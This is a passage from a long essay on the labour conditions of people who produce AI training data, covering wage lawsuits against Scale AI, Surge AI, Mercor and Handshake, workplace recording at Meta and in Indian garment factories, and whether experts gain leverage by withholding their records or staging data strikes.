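Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that Scale recruited people for its Outlier platform by promising \$25 to \$40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or refuse pay when a task ran over its time limit (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). Scale disputed the claims but agreed to a \$12.5 million settlement without admitting liability. The settlement, which has preliminary court approval, covers people who did this work while living in California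 between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026.

The sum equals about five days of Scale's 2024 revenue. King & Siegel refer only to "thousands" of workers. If 10,000 people claimed and lawyers took a third, each would get about \$830. No judge ruled on the main question, whether the workers were employees. King & Siegel, who represent employees in such cases, think Scale settled because the ABC test is hard for it to pass. That is plausible, though companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

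Becoming an employee may not end unpaid work. Chloe Agape, who sued Scale on 9 May 2025, had done similar work for it as a contractor, an hourly employee and a salaried employee. According to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*, she alleges that the company's tracking software left out meetings and phone calls, and that she got no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee. Scale replied that it worked hard to pay people fairly and would fight inaccurate claims. Agape was based in New York, so the California settlement would not cover her work there. On the day she sued, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale's pay practices that had begun by August 2024.

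Clarkson Law Firm brought a similar suit against Surge AI in San Francisco on 20 May 2025. The plaintiff alleged that Surge deliberately misclassified its annotators and gained a "major windfall in labor costs" (Bloomberg Law, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*, 2025). The firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* lists the claims, which include unpaid training and expenses, but no ruling or settlement.

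A larger suit, against Mercor, alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). A worker named White filed it in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026. A month later Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

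In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the court, and the worker's agreement often rules out a class action. Someone owed \$830 would then have to bring the claim alone, and few lawyers would find it worth taking. In another case, a federal judge enforced the arbitration agreement that a moderator of TikTok videos had signed with her employer, the contractor Telus. Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms* describes the ruling as a win for TikTok, Telus's client. The arbitration clause may therefore matter more to Mercor's contractors than the strength of their claims.

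### A lower rate for the next project

McKinney and the others sued over hours they had already worked. Contractors have even less protection against lower rates on future projects. In November 2025 Mercor ended its Musen project, on which thousands of contractors were working for Meta at \$21 an hour, and invited them to join a similar project, Nova, at \$16. For someone working 20 hours a week, the new rate meant \$100 less a week, a cut of 24 percent.

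Mercor's contractors had no shared workplace and no union, unlike GE's lathe operators at Lynn, who struck over a lower rate. Legally, Mercor had not cut anyone's wage, because one contract had ended and it was offering another. The contractors could accept \$16 or leave.

A company can also cut pay without lowering the hourly rate. A Telus worker in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* said that checking a video might take ten minutes when the system allowed, and paid for, only five. At \$14 an hour, that works out to \$7 for each hour worked. A former Outlier worker had two hours to provoke a model into a mistake, and got no pay if the model didn't make one.

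Some Handshake contractors say the company withheld their pay altogether. It removed them from projects after internal reviews, citing slow work or work from places their agreements did not allow. Some had already worked dozens of hours. One contractor objected that the company had raised no problem during the work, and others found no real way to appeal. At least one has sued Handshake over unpaid wages.

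### What the companies know about the workers

Workers have also objected to what the companies record about them. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a European privacy group, filed complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, puts the number of freelancers on Outlier at more than 900,000. According to the complaints, up to 19 trackers monitor them while they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that someone could use the resulting file to replay a whole work session as a video.

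Such a file is an interaction trace, but the complaints are about surveillance and do not establish that Scale trains models on the files. Freelancers also had to give an outside company their identity documents and a video of their face. According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), noyb also found advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook running on the platform.

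Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, notes that regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Much will depend on whether agreement counts when people have to give it to get paid work.

The breach at Mercor in spring 2026 raised a different danger, that outsiders would obtain the data an intermediary keeps. Legal claims over personal data followed. An intermediary has to hold a lot of information about people to screen them and track their hours, and some of it, such as a face or a career history, can't be changed if it is stolen. Meta also paused its work with Mercor, so contractors could lose income because of a breach they didn't cause, and compensation for leaked data would not replace that income.

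### A survey of American data workers

Individual lawsuits do not show how common these problems are. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and TechEquity, which campaigns for economic fairness in the tech industry, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The largest groups of respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize, often rating Google's search results or AI answers.

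Respondents earned a median wage of \$15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Thirty percent of respondents were paid for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits eight hours unpaid earns \$435 for 37 hours, or \$11.76 an hour. About 31 percent had had their accounts suspended, usually without pay. One Outlier worker got back in after three months because a friendly manager stepped in.

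Just over half of the workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent thought it would replace their own. These expectations may prove wrong.

The sample for TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* probably leans towards people with complaints. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then spread the survey through social media and worker networks. The questionnaire openly aimed to help organisations "working to build worker power". The report is also inconsistent in places, giving the share of independent contractors as 23 percent in one passage and 19 percent in another. The survey is better evidence that these conditions exist at several large contractors than of how widespread they are.

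The survey complicates the lawsuits because independent contractors had a median wage of \$20.50, about the same as full-time employees and well above the \$14.60 of part-time employees. Being an employee evidently doesn't guarantee good pay. Kirn Gill II, a Telus rater in Missouri who earns \$14 an hour, expected to lose the job when the state's minimum wage rose to \$15, because Telus could find cheaper people elsewhere. But contractors did more unpaid work. More than half had not been paid for training, compared with a tenth of full-time employees.

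### Do professionals face the same risks?

A lawyer paid \$400 an hour and a rater paid \$15 may have similar contracts. Either can lose a project overnight, wait without pay or have a reviewer reject finished work. If both wait five unpaid hours for every ten paid ones, the lawyer averages \$267 an hour and the rater \$10, which is below the minimum wage in many American states.

Some legal protections help the lawyer less. Suppose a company refuses to pay for 10 of the lawyer's 40 hours. The lawyer has lost \$4,000 but still averages \$300 an hour, so a minimum-wage claim would fail, leaving only a claim for breach of contract, perhaps in arbitration. California also exempts licensed lawyers, engineers and some other professionals from the ABC test while they practise their profession, and applies an older, looser test instead. Grading a model's legal memo may not count as practising law.

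I think the same contract leaves both exposed, but the lawyer risks less because they have paying clients to return to. A degree alone doesn't put someone in the lawyer's position. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in biology, but then gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. The worker thought companies were taking advantage of people whose degrees had little value in the job market.

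### What Google's raters won

Google's raters have won more by organising than data workers have yet won through any of the lawsuits. In 2023, with the support of the Alphabet Workers Union, the raters got their first pay rise. Some who had been earning as little as \$10 an hour went to \$14 immediately, with a promise of \$15 by the end of the year. The extra \$4 an hour is worth about \$6,000 a year to someone working 29 hours a week, whereas the settlement with Scale is a one-time payment.

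The raise did not protect their jobs. Many of the raters worked for the contractor Appen, and in January 2024 Google gave notice that it was ending Appen's contract. Google said this was part of a supplier review, and I know of no evidence that the raise caused it. Still, raters who win a raise from a contractor can lose it when the client changes contractors.

Raters at GlobalLogic, another of Google's contractors, have had less success. They want equal pay, paid leave and job security, but the company employs some of them directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, on different terms. A raise at one firm doesn't extend to people doing the same work at another. In August 2025 GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI, and some raters alleged retaliation for speaking out. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible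 for working conditions.

Accenture employees who wrote help pages for Google did better. As employees, they had a legal right to bargain, and in 2024 they won a collective contract that gives them 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay.

### Taking the client to court in Kenya

Workers in Kenya have tried to hold Meta responsible for how its contractors treat them. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions and the psychological harm of the job. More than 180 other moderators went to court in 2023 after Sama ended its moderation work and dismissed them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company that did not employ the moderators. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and allowed both cases to go ahead,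 but it did not award the moderators any money.

Sama also labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI's contracts paid Sama \$12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between about \$1.32 and \$2. The workers therefore received at most 16 percent of the price, compared with the roughly two thirds that Mercor pays its contractors. Sama replied that the fee also covered its buildings, benefits and managers.

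In May 2023 more than 150 moderators and data workers in Nairobi voted to form a union, and data labellers there later founded their own association. International unions have since published standards for safe content moderation, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that no major tech company had put these or similar recommendations into practice.

The raters and the Kenyan moderators knew which company they were ultimately working for, so they could campaign against Google, which had a reputation to protect, or sue Meta, which had money to pay damages. Expert contractors who cannot name the client can put pressure only on the intermediary, which may have little power to raise a rate that depends on what the client will pay.

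## Can employees refuse to be recorded at work?

Raters and moderators fought mostly over pay and working conditions. In 2026, workers at Meta and in several Indian garment factories objected to the recording itself. A contractor who dislikes a project can turn down the next one, but an employee whose employer starts recording may have to accept it or leave, unless the employer needs the employee's consent and the employee can safely refuse.

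### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid here if it meets four conditions, which resemble those in European data protection law. The lawyer who reviews software contracts gives informed consent if they know what the software logs, who will receive the logs and that the logs will be used to train a model. Consent is specific if it covers a stated purpose, so agreeing to logging for security does not cover using the logs to train a contract-review model.

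Refusing to be recorded carries no penalty if a lawyer keeps the same pay, work and prospects as before. Missing out on a bonus offered for being recorded is not a penalty, because the lawyer ends up where they would have been if nobody had asked.

Finally, consent is revocable if the lawyer can change their mind. Stopping future recording is easier than withdrawing earlier records, because deleting a log does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

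### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

On 21 April 2026, Meta announced to its American employees a keystroke logger called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which ran on work-related apps and took occasional snapshots of the screen. A Meta researcher wrote in the announcement that employees could improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work", according to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A day earlier, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them.

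When a Meta employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes the exchange and reports that Meta could not use the tool in Europe because of privacy and labour laws there. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

Employees knew the purpose of the recording from the start but learned its extent gradually. In late May Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that MCI was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent to recorded employees. One employee analysed the log files with Anthropic's Claude and concluded that they included code changes, web addresses and copied text. She thought they could support "a complete behavioral model of how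 a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss the details.

Meta said it would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. That excludes one worrying use but does not specify which models Meta would train or for what work. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at noyb, the privacy group that filed the complaints against Scale, objected that employees had written their messages to do their jobs, and that feeding those messages into a model is incompatible with that purpose.

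Employees could not withdraw their records either. Meta told them that it could not look up or delete any one person's data because it separated the data from identifying information, a step meant to protect their privacy.

In May employees put up flyers that called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and cited the federal law that protects workers who organise, according to TNW (2026). Signers of the *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative*, many of whom gave their names and job titles, complained that Meta had shown them no completed privacy review and had let executives opt out. Bosworth said the project had completed a review. More than 1,500 employees had signed by early June, according to RTTNews' *Meta Scales Back Employee Activity Tracking Program Following Staff Backlash* (2026), and Business Standard later reported more than 1,800. That is about 2 percent of Meta's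 workforce worldwide, though the company was recording only American employees.

In June Meta let employees pause its tracking tool for up to 30 minutes at a time, and some could also request an exemption, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). To avoid being recorded for an eight-hour day, an employee would have had to pause the tool 16 times, if the software allowed that. The pause gave people privacy to book a medical appointment, but it did not let them refuse to be recorded. Employees who requested an exemption had to tell the company that they objected, in a year when it was laying people off.

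Meta then suspended the recording because of a security failure. The company learned on 18 June that anyone who worked there could open the data, and its first fix did not work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports 45,000 exposed tables, which included private conversations and performance data.

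Meta said it had no sign that employees had accessed the data improperly, and paused the programme on 22 June. One employee pointed out that thousands of staff had opened personal tax and medical information on their work computers, as Paul and Singh reported for Reuters. Meta had promised to protect the data, so even employees who were happy to take part had not agreed to what happened.

In mid-September, Business Standard reported that participation would be optional if Meta revived the suspended programme, which would give employees their first real chance to refuse. Meta had not explained how it had used the data it already held, or whether it had trained any models on it.

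### Head cameras in Indian garment factories

In April 2026 a video of Indian garment workers sewing with cameras strapped to their heads spread online. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* traced it to a Pearl Global factory in Gurugram, near Delhi. The cameras came from Egolab.AI, a startup that two teenagers founded in January and an American company, Build AI, bought in March. Both companies collect first-person video of manual work to sell to robot developers. Training robots to imitate the work in such video is cheaper than having people operate robots by remote control.

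Egolab offered factory owners free efficiency reports made from the same footage. In a sample report, it calculated that workers were idle for 2.2 hours a day, at a cost of 33,000 rupees (about \$350), and noted when they gathered near the person wearing camera 2. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, says that some other factories were paid, while many workers did not fully know how companies would use the recordings.

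Most of what is known about the workers' side comes from The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), first published by openDemocracy. It draws on interviews with 20 workers at Pearl Global and at Pearl Apparel, an unconnected company with a similar name. At Pearl Apparel, human resources staff said the cameras would show clients the quality of the work, bring in orders and raise everyone's pay. Other workers heard that the footage was for "training" but not who or what it would train, and some managers did not know either.

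In its pitch to factories, Egolab said that workers volunteered and could withdraw at any time. Workers at Pearl Global, who were paid only a carton of mango drink for being recorded, told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, aloud or in writing. Egolab's head of business operations replied that the company had taken consent "in our own way" and did not elaborate.

Several workers opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips that included everything they had said. Others complained that the devices grew hot and gave them headaches. Supervisors told them to put the cameras back on. Workers took them off to go to the toilet and did not put them back on, or kept removing them to spoil the footage. One manager said that no worker wore a camera for all eight hours.

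The recording trial ended at both factories after two weeks, and nobody explained why. The workers' resistance probably contributed, since it left Egolab with patchy footage and the owners without useful reports. Strikes over wages, which were spreading through the area at the same time, may also have influenced the decision. More than a thousand Pearl Global workers refused to start a shift and won a pay rise in line with a higher minimum wage.

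The tailors also had an advantage over Meta's employees, because a head camera records little of use unless the wearer cooperates, whereas employees cannot remove a keystroke logger.

Recording continued elsewhere. In October, NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) described Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in the southern city of Karur for \$90 a month. She was wearing a camera for the third time and learned from NPR's reporter that the footage was for training robots.

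A company was more honest with market vendors in Bengaluru. It told them it would use their footage to train robots, and several said it had warned them that the robots might eventually do their work. It paid 300 rupees (about \$3) an hour, according to Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026). By comparison, one Pearl Global tailor earned 18,500 rupees a month after the pay rise, or roughly 90 rupees an hour if he worked 26 eight-hour days.

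| Was consent... | Meta, April 2026 | Pearl factories | Bengaluru vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed? | Partly, since the full extent came out later | No | Largely |
| Specific to a purpose? | Partly, limited to training AI models | No | Yes, training robots |
| Free of penalty for refusal? | Employees could not refuse | Doubtful, since supervisors insisted | Apparently, apart from losing the fee |
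| Revocable? | No | On paper | Unclear |

### Can an employee's consent be free?

Unlike employees, the vendors run their own businesses, so they had no employer to fear. According to an analysis by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the balance of power over workplace AI favours the employer. Some argue that an employee's consent to being recorded cannot be free.

1. Consent is valid only if the person can refuse without a penalty.
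2. An employer controls an employee's tasks, pay, promotion and, usually, dismissal.
3. Losing the job usually hurts the employee more than losing the employee hurts the employer.
4. The employee cannot check whether a refusal later counted against them.
5. The employee therefore has reason to fear refusing, even if the employer makes no threat.
6. So a yes may show only that the employee was afraid to say no, and the employer cannot treat it as free consent.

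Employers are unlikely to dispute the second premise. Whether the third holds depends on the worker, since an engineer with offers from several companies is in a stronger position than a packer who told NPR that she only knows how to do her current job. The fourth matters most. If Meta had laid off an employee the week after they requested an exemption, it would have been hard for the employee or a court to find out whether the request played a part.

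An employer's power over employees probably doesn't invalidate every agreement to be recorded. Employees also accept overtime, transfers and the job itself from someone with power over them, and few people think that all of those agreements are invalid. A more defensible view is that a signature is weak evidence of consent, and that the employer should have to show that refusing is safe. The employer could count the people who refused and compare their later pay, promotions and dismissals with those of similar colleagues who agreed. An employer that has had no refusals can't make this comparison.

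Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that no federal law in the United States limits workplace monitoring software, which companies traditionally used to look for misconduct or time spent on things other than work. Defenders of recording can point to this history, but a legal right to record without asking is not the same as consent, and the purpose has changed. Unlike a security log, which can hurt a lawyer who has done something wrong, a training log becomes more useful for replacing lawyers the better they work.

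A general clause in an employment contract does not solve this problem, because someone signing it on their first day cannot know what AI the employer will want to train years later. Saruparia and Kachhawaha (2026) go further in *Why Employment Surveillance Clauses Are Void, Not Just Risky, Under DPDP Regime*, arguing that the surveillance clauses now routine in Indian employment contracts have no legal force.

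Another reply is that wages already pay for the work and everything it produces. A firm owns the contracts its lawyers draft, so it might as well own the record of how they drafted them. This argument is most persuasive for highly paid staff, who can usually afford to leave. The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI* reports that median pay at Meta was \$388,200.

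But employees already at Meta in April had agreed to their salaries before MCI existed, and the median had just fallen by 7 percent. New recruits could ask for more money because of the recording before joining, but existing staff could bargain for it only if they were ready to quit. The salaries of American employees also did not pay for the messages that MCI captured from their colleagues abroad.

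Employers could also pay volunteers to be recorded, and many people seem willing. In Hürriyet Daily News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, a housewife who films herself slicing mangoes told AFP, "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?"

Paying the people recorded need not cost much. Build AI published 100,000 hours of footage in December 2025. Paying the people in it at the Bengaluru rate would have cost about \$310,000, or 1.4 percent of the \$22 million that the company's chief executive says it has raised. Egolab's target of 100 million hours would cost about \$310 million at the same rate, so its customers would have to cover the expense. Scroll cites an estimate that robotics labs will spend between \$1.5 billion and \$50 billion on 100 million to one billion hours. The low end, \$1.5 billion, would come to \$15 an hour for 100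 million hours, five times the vendors' rate, but only \$1.50 an hour for one billion hours.

At a meeting on 30 April, Mark Zuckerberg gave employees a reason for not relying on hired volunteers. "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things," he said, adding that Meta's staff were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. If he is right, that is a good reason to offer employees more than a contractor's rate, but not to make recording compulsory. Paying for volunteers is probably the best of the three replies, because it accepts that people should be able to say no. But inside a company, it only works if the manager who decides on promotions is not the person asking employees to volunteer.

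### When a colleague agrees

If the lawyer's consent meets all four conditions, the developer can use the lawyer's own records. But those records may also include other people, such as the colleague abroad who wrote a message to the lawyer and may not have agreed to this use. Human Rights Research Center describes a similar gap at Pronto, an Indian company whose domestic workers wear cameras in customers' homes. The company's privacy rules protect the customers but largely leave out the workers.

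Even with every trace of other people removed, the decision would not be purely personal. A model trained on the lawyer's reviews can weaken the bargaining position of lawyers who were never recorded or paid, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 workers. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru, told Scroll that it does not matter whose hands appear in footage of sewing, because there is no direct link between the person recorded and the person harmed. Futurism reports that a Meta engineer raised a similar concern in a post that nearly 20,000 colleagues saw. The engineer did not want to live in a world where people, "employees or otherwise", are exploited for their training data.

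People often create competition for their colleagues without asking them. A master tailor who trains ten apprentices may lower the wages of other tailors, but few people think those tailors should have a veto. A model trained on recordings of a tailor can have a larger effect, because a company can copy it into every factory that can afford the robots, while an apprentice takes years to train and can work in only one place. But giving each worker a veto would still be unfair, because one objector could stop everyone else from earning a fee. Kapoor concludes that workers need collective rights over such data.

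A refusal at one workplace would still not protect the whole trade. The tailors near Delhi stopped wearing the cameras in April. By June, a tailor named Sushmitha, who has her own shop in the Bengaluru market, had been recording herself for about a week. She told Newslaundry that it did not feel okay, but that she was now getting paid for it.

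## Can experts gain leverage by holding back what they know?

Employees who cannot stop an employer from recording them can still limit what the recording contains, for example by leaving the reasons for a change out of the file. If enough of them do this, the employer gets a worse model and may have to offer something in return for a better one. This works only if people hold back when they learn what the records are for, and if the model is worse as a result.

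### Two videos and a \$10 bonus

Cullen and colleagues used a survey experiment to test their theory's prediction that workers will hold back. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and randomly assigned each person to one of two animated videos of about two minutes. Both showed AI handling customer calls, filing expense reports and making slides. Only one explained that AI can learn these tasks from recordings of employees, so that "the data you produce every day" could teach a model some of the viewer's own skills.

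Viewers of that video were more reluctant to pass on what they knew to their employers. The share unwilling to document their work in detail rose from 9.7 to 14 percent, and the share unwilling to accept more monitoring rose from 19.5 to 24.2 percent. The share unwilling to give a recorded demonstration rose from 12.2 to 14.7 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Averaged over five such questions, unwillingness rose by about a third, from 12.8 to 17.2 percent. The video had no clear effect on whether people said they would work more slowly or less well under monitoring.

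Saying no in a survey has no consequences, so the researchers also asked participants for permission to train an AI model to imitate survey takers, using their answers from that day. Such models threaten the income that everyone in the sample earned from surveys. About 5 percent of the control group refused, compared with 8 percent of those who had seen the video about training, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

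The effect was much larger in a new version of the experiment with 971 participants, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's description of the March 2026 draft. This time the researchers offered each person a \$10 bonus for their past survey data, and 41 percent of those told about AI training turned it down, compared with 25 percent of the control group. With about 485 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than six points.

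| | September 2025 draft | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the training video mentioned | Records of people's work | Also the viewer's own survey answers |
| What the researchers asked for | That day's answers, for no extra pay | Past survey data, for \$10 |
| Refused, control group | 5% | 25% |
| Refused, told about AI training | 8% | 41% |
| Question about future surveys | What payment would you require? | Would you take part at your existing wage? |

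Several things changed between the two versions, so comparing them does not show which change mattered, though the mention of people's own answers probably did. In the earlier version, the researchers told both groups about the plan to build an artificial panel of survey takers just before asking for their data, so the control group also learned what the data was for. Surprisingly, many more people refused when the researchers offered money, perhaps because past surveys reveal more about a person than one day's answers, and because an offer of \$10 suggests that the data is worth having.

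Some people turn down small sums for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In *Leaving Money on the Table* (2025), a study of how people want to be paid for a survey, almost 20 percent of participants actively refused payment. There should be about as many such people in each of Cullen and colleagues' groups, so the video's effect is the 16-point gap, not the whole 41 percent. The people who refused also gained no leverage, since they gave up \$10 and received no better offer.

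### What happens to the price when others are for sale

The 2025 version came closer to a negotiation. The researchers asked what payment people would want for a 100-minute survey designed to help an AI model answer as they would. They warned about half of the participants, chosen at random, that if the price was too high, "we may seek to use others' survey data instead".

| Average payment requested | Control group | Told about AI training | Difference |
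|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | \$49 | \$63 | \$13 |
| Warned about competitors | \$37 | \$42 | \$4 |

People who knew about AI training asked for \$13 more than people who didn't when the researchers did not mention competitors, and \$4 more when they did. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the gap between \$13 and \$4 could also be due to chance. Still, the pattern is what one would expect of Mercor's contractors, who know that the company has a long list of other experts. Informed people who were told about competitors asked for less than uninformed people who were not told.

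### Survey takers and professionals

Prolific's participants resemble professionals more than one might expect. In the 2025 sample, salaried workers earned \$86,502 a year on average, and 72 percent of all participants managed someone. The largest groups worked in management, computing and finance. But only 11 people (about 1 percent) had legal jobs, and 34 percent belonged to a union, roughly three times the national share.

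The bigger difference is that they were selling survey answers, which are a sideline, while a lawyer's contract reviews are a career. A lawyer therefore has more to protect and might refuse more often, but also has more to fear from refusing an employer. Many employees have no choice. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which 90 percent of the American firms that collect data on their workers said workers could not opt out.

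Survey takers may also be unusually alert to the threat of being replaced by AI. Most participants in Prolific's *Majority of Survey Participants View AI Replacements with Skepticism* (2026) were uncomfortable with AI stand-ins. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people value their records more once they know what the records are for, but weaker evidence of how many employees would act on this at work.

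### Knowledge hiding among colleagues

Employees hid knowledge from one another long before AI. Organisational researchers define knowledge hiding as deliberately concealing something a colleague has asked for. Alexander Serenko and Nick Bontis (2016) surveyed 691 employees of 15 North American credit unions and found that people who felt insecure in their jobs reported hiding more knowledge. Participants also thought they hid less than their co-workers did, so self-reports probably understate how much people hide.

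Matej Černe and colleagues (2014) asked 240 employees how much knowledge they hid from coworkers and compared the answers with supervisors' ratings of their creativity. Those who hid more were rated less creative, and the researchers argue that coworkers retaliate by hiding knowledge too. A follow-up experiment with students supported this. Withholding knowledge can therefore hurt the person who does it, even if no AI model is involved.

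A field experiment suggests that much know-how stays with one person mainly because nobody asks for it. Jason Sandvik and colleagues (2020) randomly paired agents at a sales call centre and had some pairs meet to ask each other for advice. Sales in those pairs rose by more than 20 percent, and the gains lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Bonuses for the pair's joint sales, which rewarded agents for sharing, had a smaller effect that soon faded. Recording software collects what the best agents do whether or not anyone asks them.

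None of these studies observed people hiding knowledge from an AI system. Ekelhart and colleagues cite recent work that links worries about AI and automation to knowledge hiding. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes surveys of self-reported quiet resistance and sabotage. It also describes a theory from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo that AI is holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs.

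### When holding back pays off

Suppose a lawyer earns \$160,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, and a model trained on complete records would cut those earnings by \$25,000. Keeping knowledge out of the records takes the lawyer two extra hours a week, for example by making calls instead of sending emails. That adds up to 100 hours a year, worth \$8,000 at the lawyer's usual rate. If no one else at the firm handles pharmaceutical licences, the model cannot learn the work from anyone else, and holding back saves \$25,000. If nine colleagues review the same kind of contract and the model learns nearly as much from them, holding back might save only \$2,000.

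Experts with rare skills have the most to gain from holding back what they know, but theirs are also the records an employer most wants. The employer can respond by paying them more, which would show that they have leverage, or by making documentation a condition of the job. Most American employees work without a fixed term, so an employer can usually dismiss someone who refuses to document their work. American labour law protects employees who strike together, but generally not those who stay at work and deliberately slow down.

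A contractor can decline the next batch. Accepting it and deliberately submitting poor examples would probably breach the agreement, and a reviewer might notice and remove the contractor from the platform.

In a Financial Times article quoted by MIT News, Danielle Li, one of the experiment's three authors, instead advises workers to use AI to expand their skills, for example by "building complementary capabilities". She also advises them, as citizens, to press for clearer rights over their data.

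### How many people have to withhold?

A model usually improves quickly with its first examples and more slowly after that. Suppose a contract-review model misses 10 percent of the dangerous clauses, and its miss rate is proportional to n^(−0.2), where n is the number of training records. The exponent is invented for illustration, but power-law curves like this one are typical.

| Share of records withheld | Clauses missed |
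|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| 10% | 10.2% |
| 30% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 11.5% |
| 90% | 15.8% |

If a tenth of the lawyers withheld their records, the employer would hardly notice. Researchers who study "data leverage", the influence people have over a company because it needs their data, have simulated what larger groups could do. The best-known tactic is the data strike, in which people delete their data or stop supplying it.

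*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on users' past ratings. The simulated strikers deleted their histories but kept using the service as guests. Moderately large strikes reduced accuracy to the level of the best systems of 1999. Accuracy fell for the strikers because their recommendations were no longer personal, and for everyone else because the model had less data.

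Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* estimated that a strike would need 30 percent of Netflix's users, or about 55 million people. That may be too low, since Vincent and colleagues found that strikes had more power over small recommenders. They also cite surveys in which 28 to 35 percent of consumers had taken part in a boycott or deliberately bought from a company they approved of. A Netflix strike would need about the same share of people to act against one company at the same time.

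Strikers can achieve more by choosing who joins. *Data Leverage* (2020) suggests recruiting heavy users, whose data has disproportionate influence, or trying to spoil recommendations for a single genre. Similarly, all the lawyers who handle pharmaceutical licences could withhold their records. The model's overall score would barely change, but the model could become useless for those licences.

Coordination matters for the same reason. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) show this with a simple example in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*. A model answers questions on two equally common topics. It is always right about a topic if at least one training example on it remains. Otherwise it guesses and is wrong half the time. People can delete as many examples as one topic has on average. The number of examples per topic varies by chance, and in three cases out of four at least one topic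 has few enough examples for people to delete them all.

A group that can see all the data picks the smaller topic and succeeds 75 percent of the time. People who cannot share information have to guess which topic to target and succeed 50 percent of the time. Each success makes the model wrong on a quarter of all questions, so the group raises the average error rate to 18.75 percent (0.75 × 25), while the uncoordinated people raise it to 12.5 percent. In tests on image-recognition models, carefully chosen deletions clearly did more damage than random ones.

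These results assume that companies remove deleted data from their models. Cianfarani and Cohen note that methods for making a model forget are not yet ready for large-scale use, and Meta told employees that it could not even find one person's records. Most employees could withhold only future records, so a model would get worse gradually as its existing records went out of date.

People can also give their data to a competitor. In simulations, a small competitor that received data from 20 percent of users could in some cases get 80 percent of the way to the larger company's performance (Vincent and Hecht, 2021, *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*). This is a good threat against a company that users dislike, but it does little for lawyers worried about their pay, because a second good contract-review model gives employers another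 substitute for them.

Experts face a harder problem than film fans because a developer may need so few of them. In the earlier example, five lawyers out of 1,000 were enough to train a model that lowered everyone's wage. A strike would fail unless at least 996 held out. Each lawyer would also be tempted to free-ride, since one who takes \$40,000 for a hundred hours of demonstrations still benefits if everyone else refuses. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) names free-riding as a classic obstacle to collective action on data.

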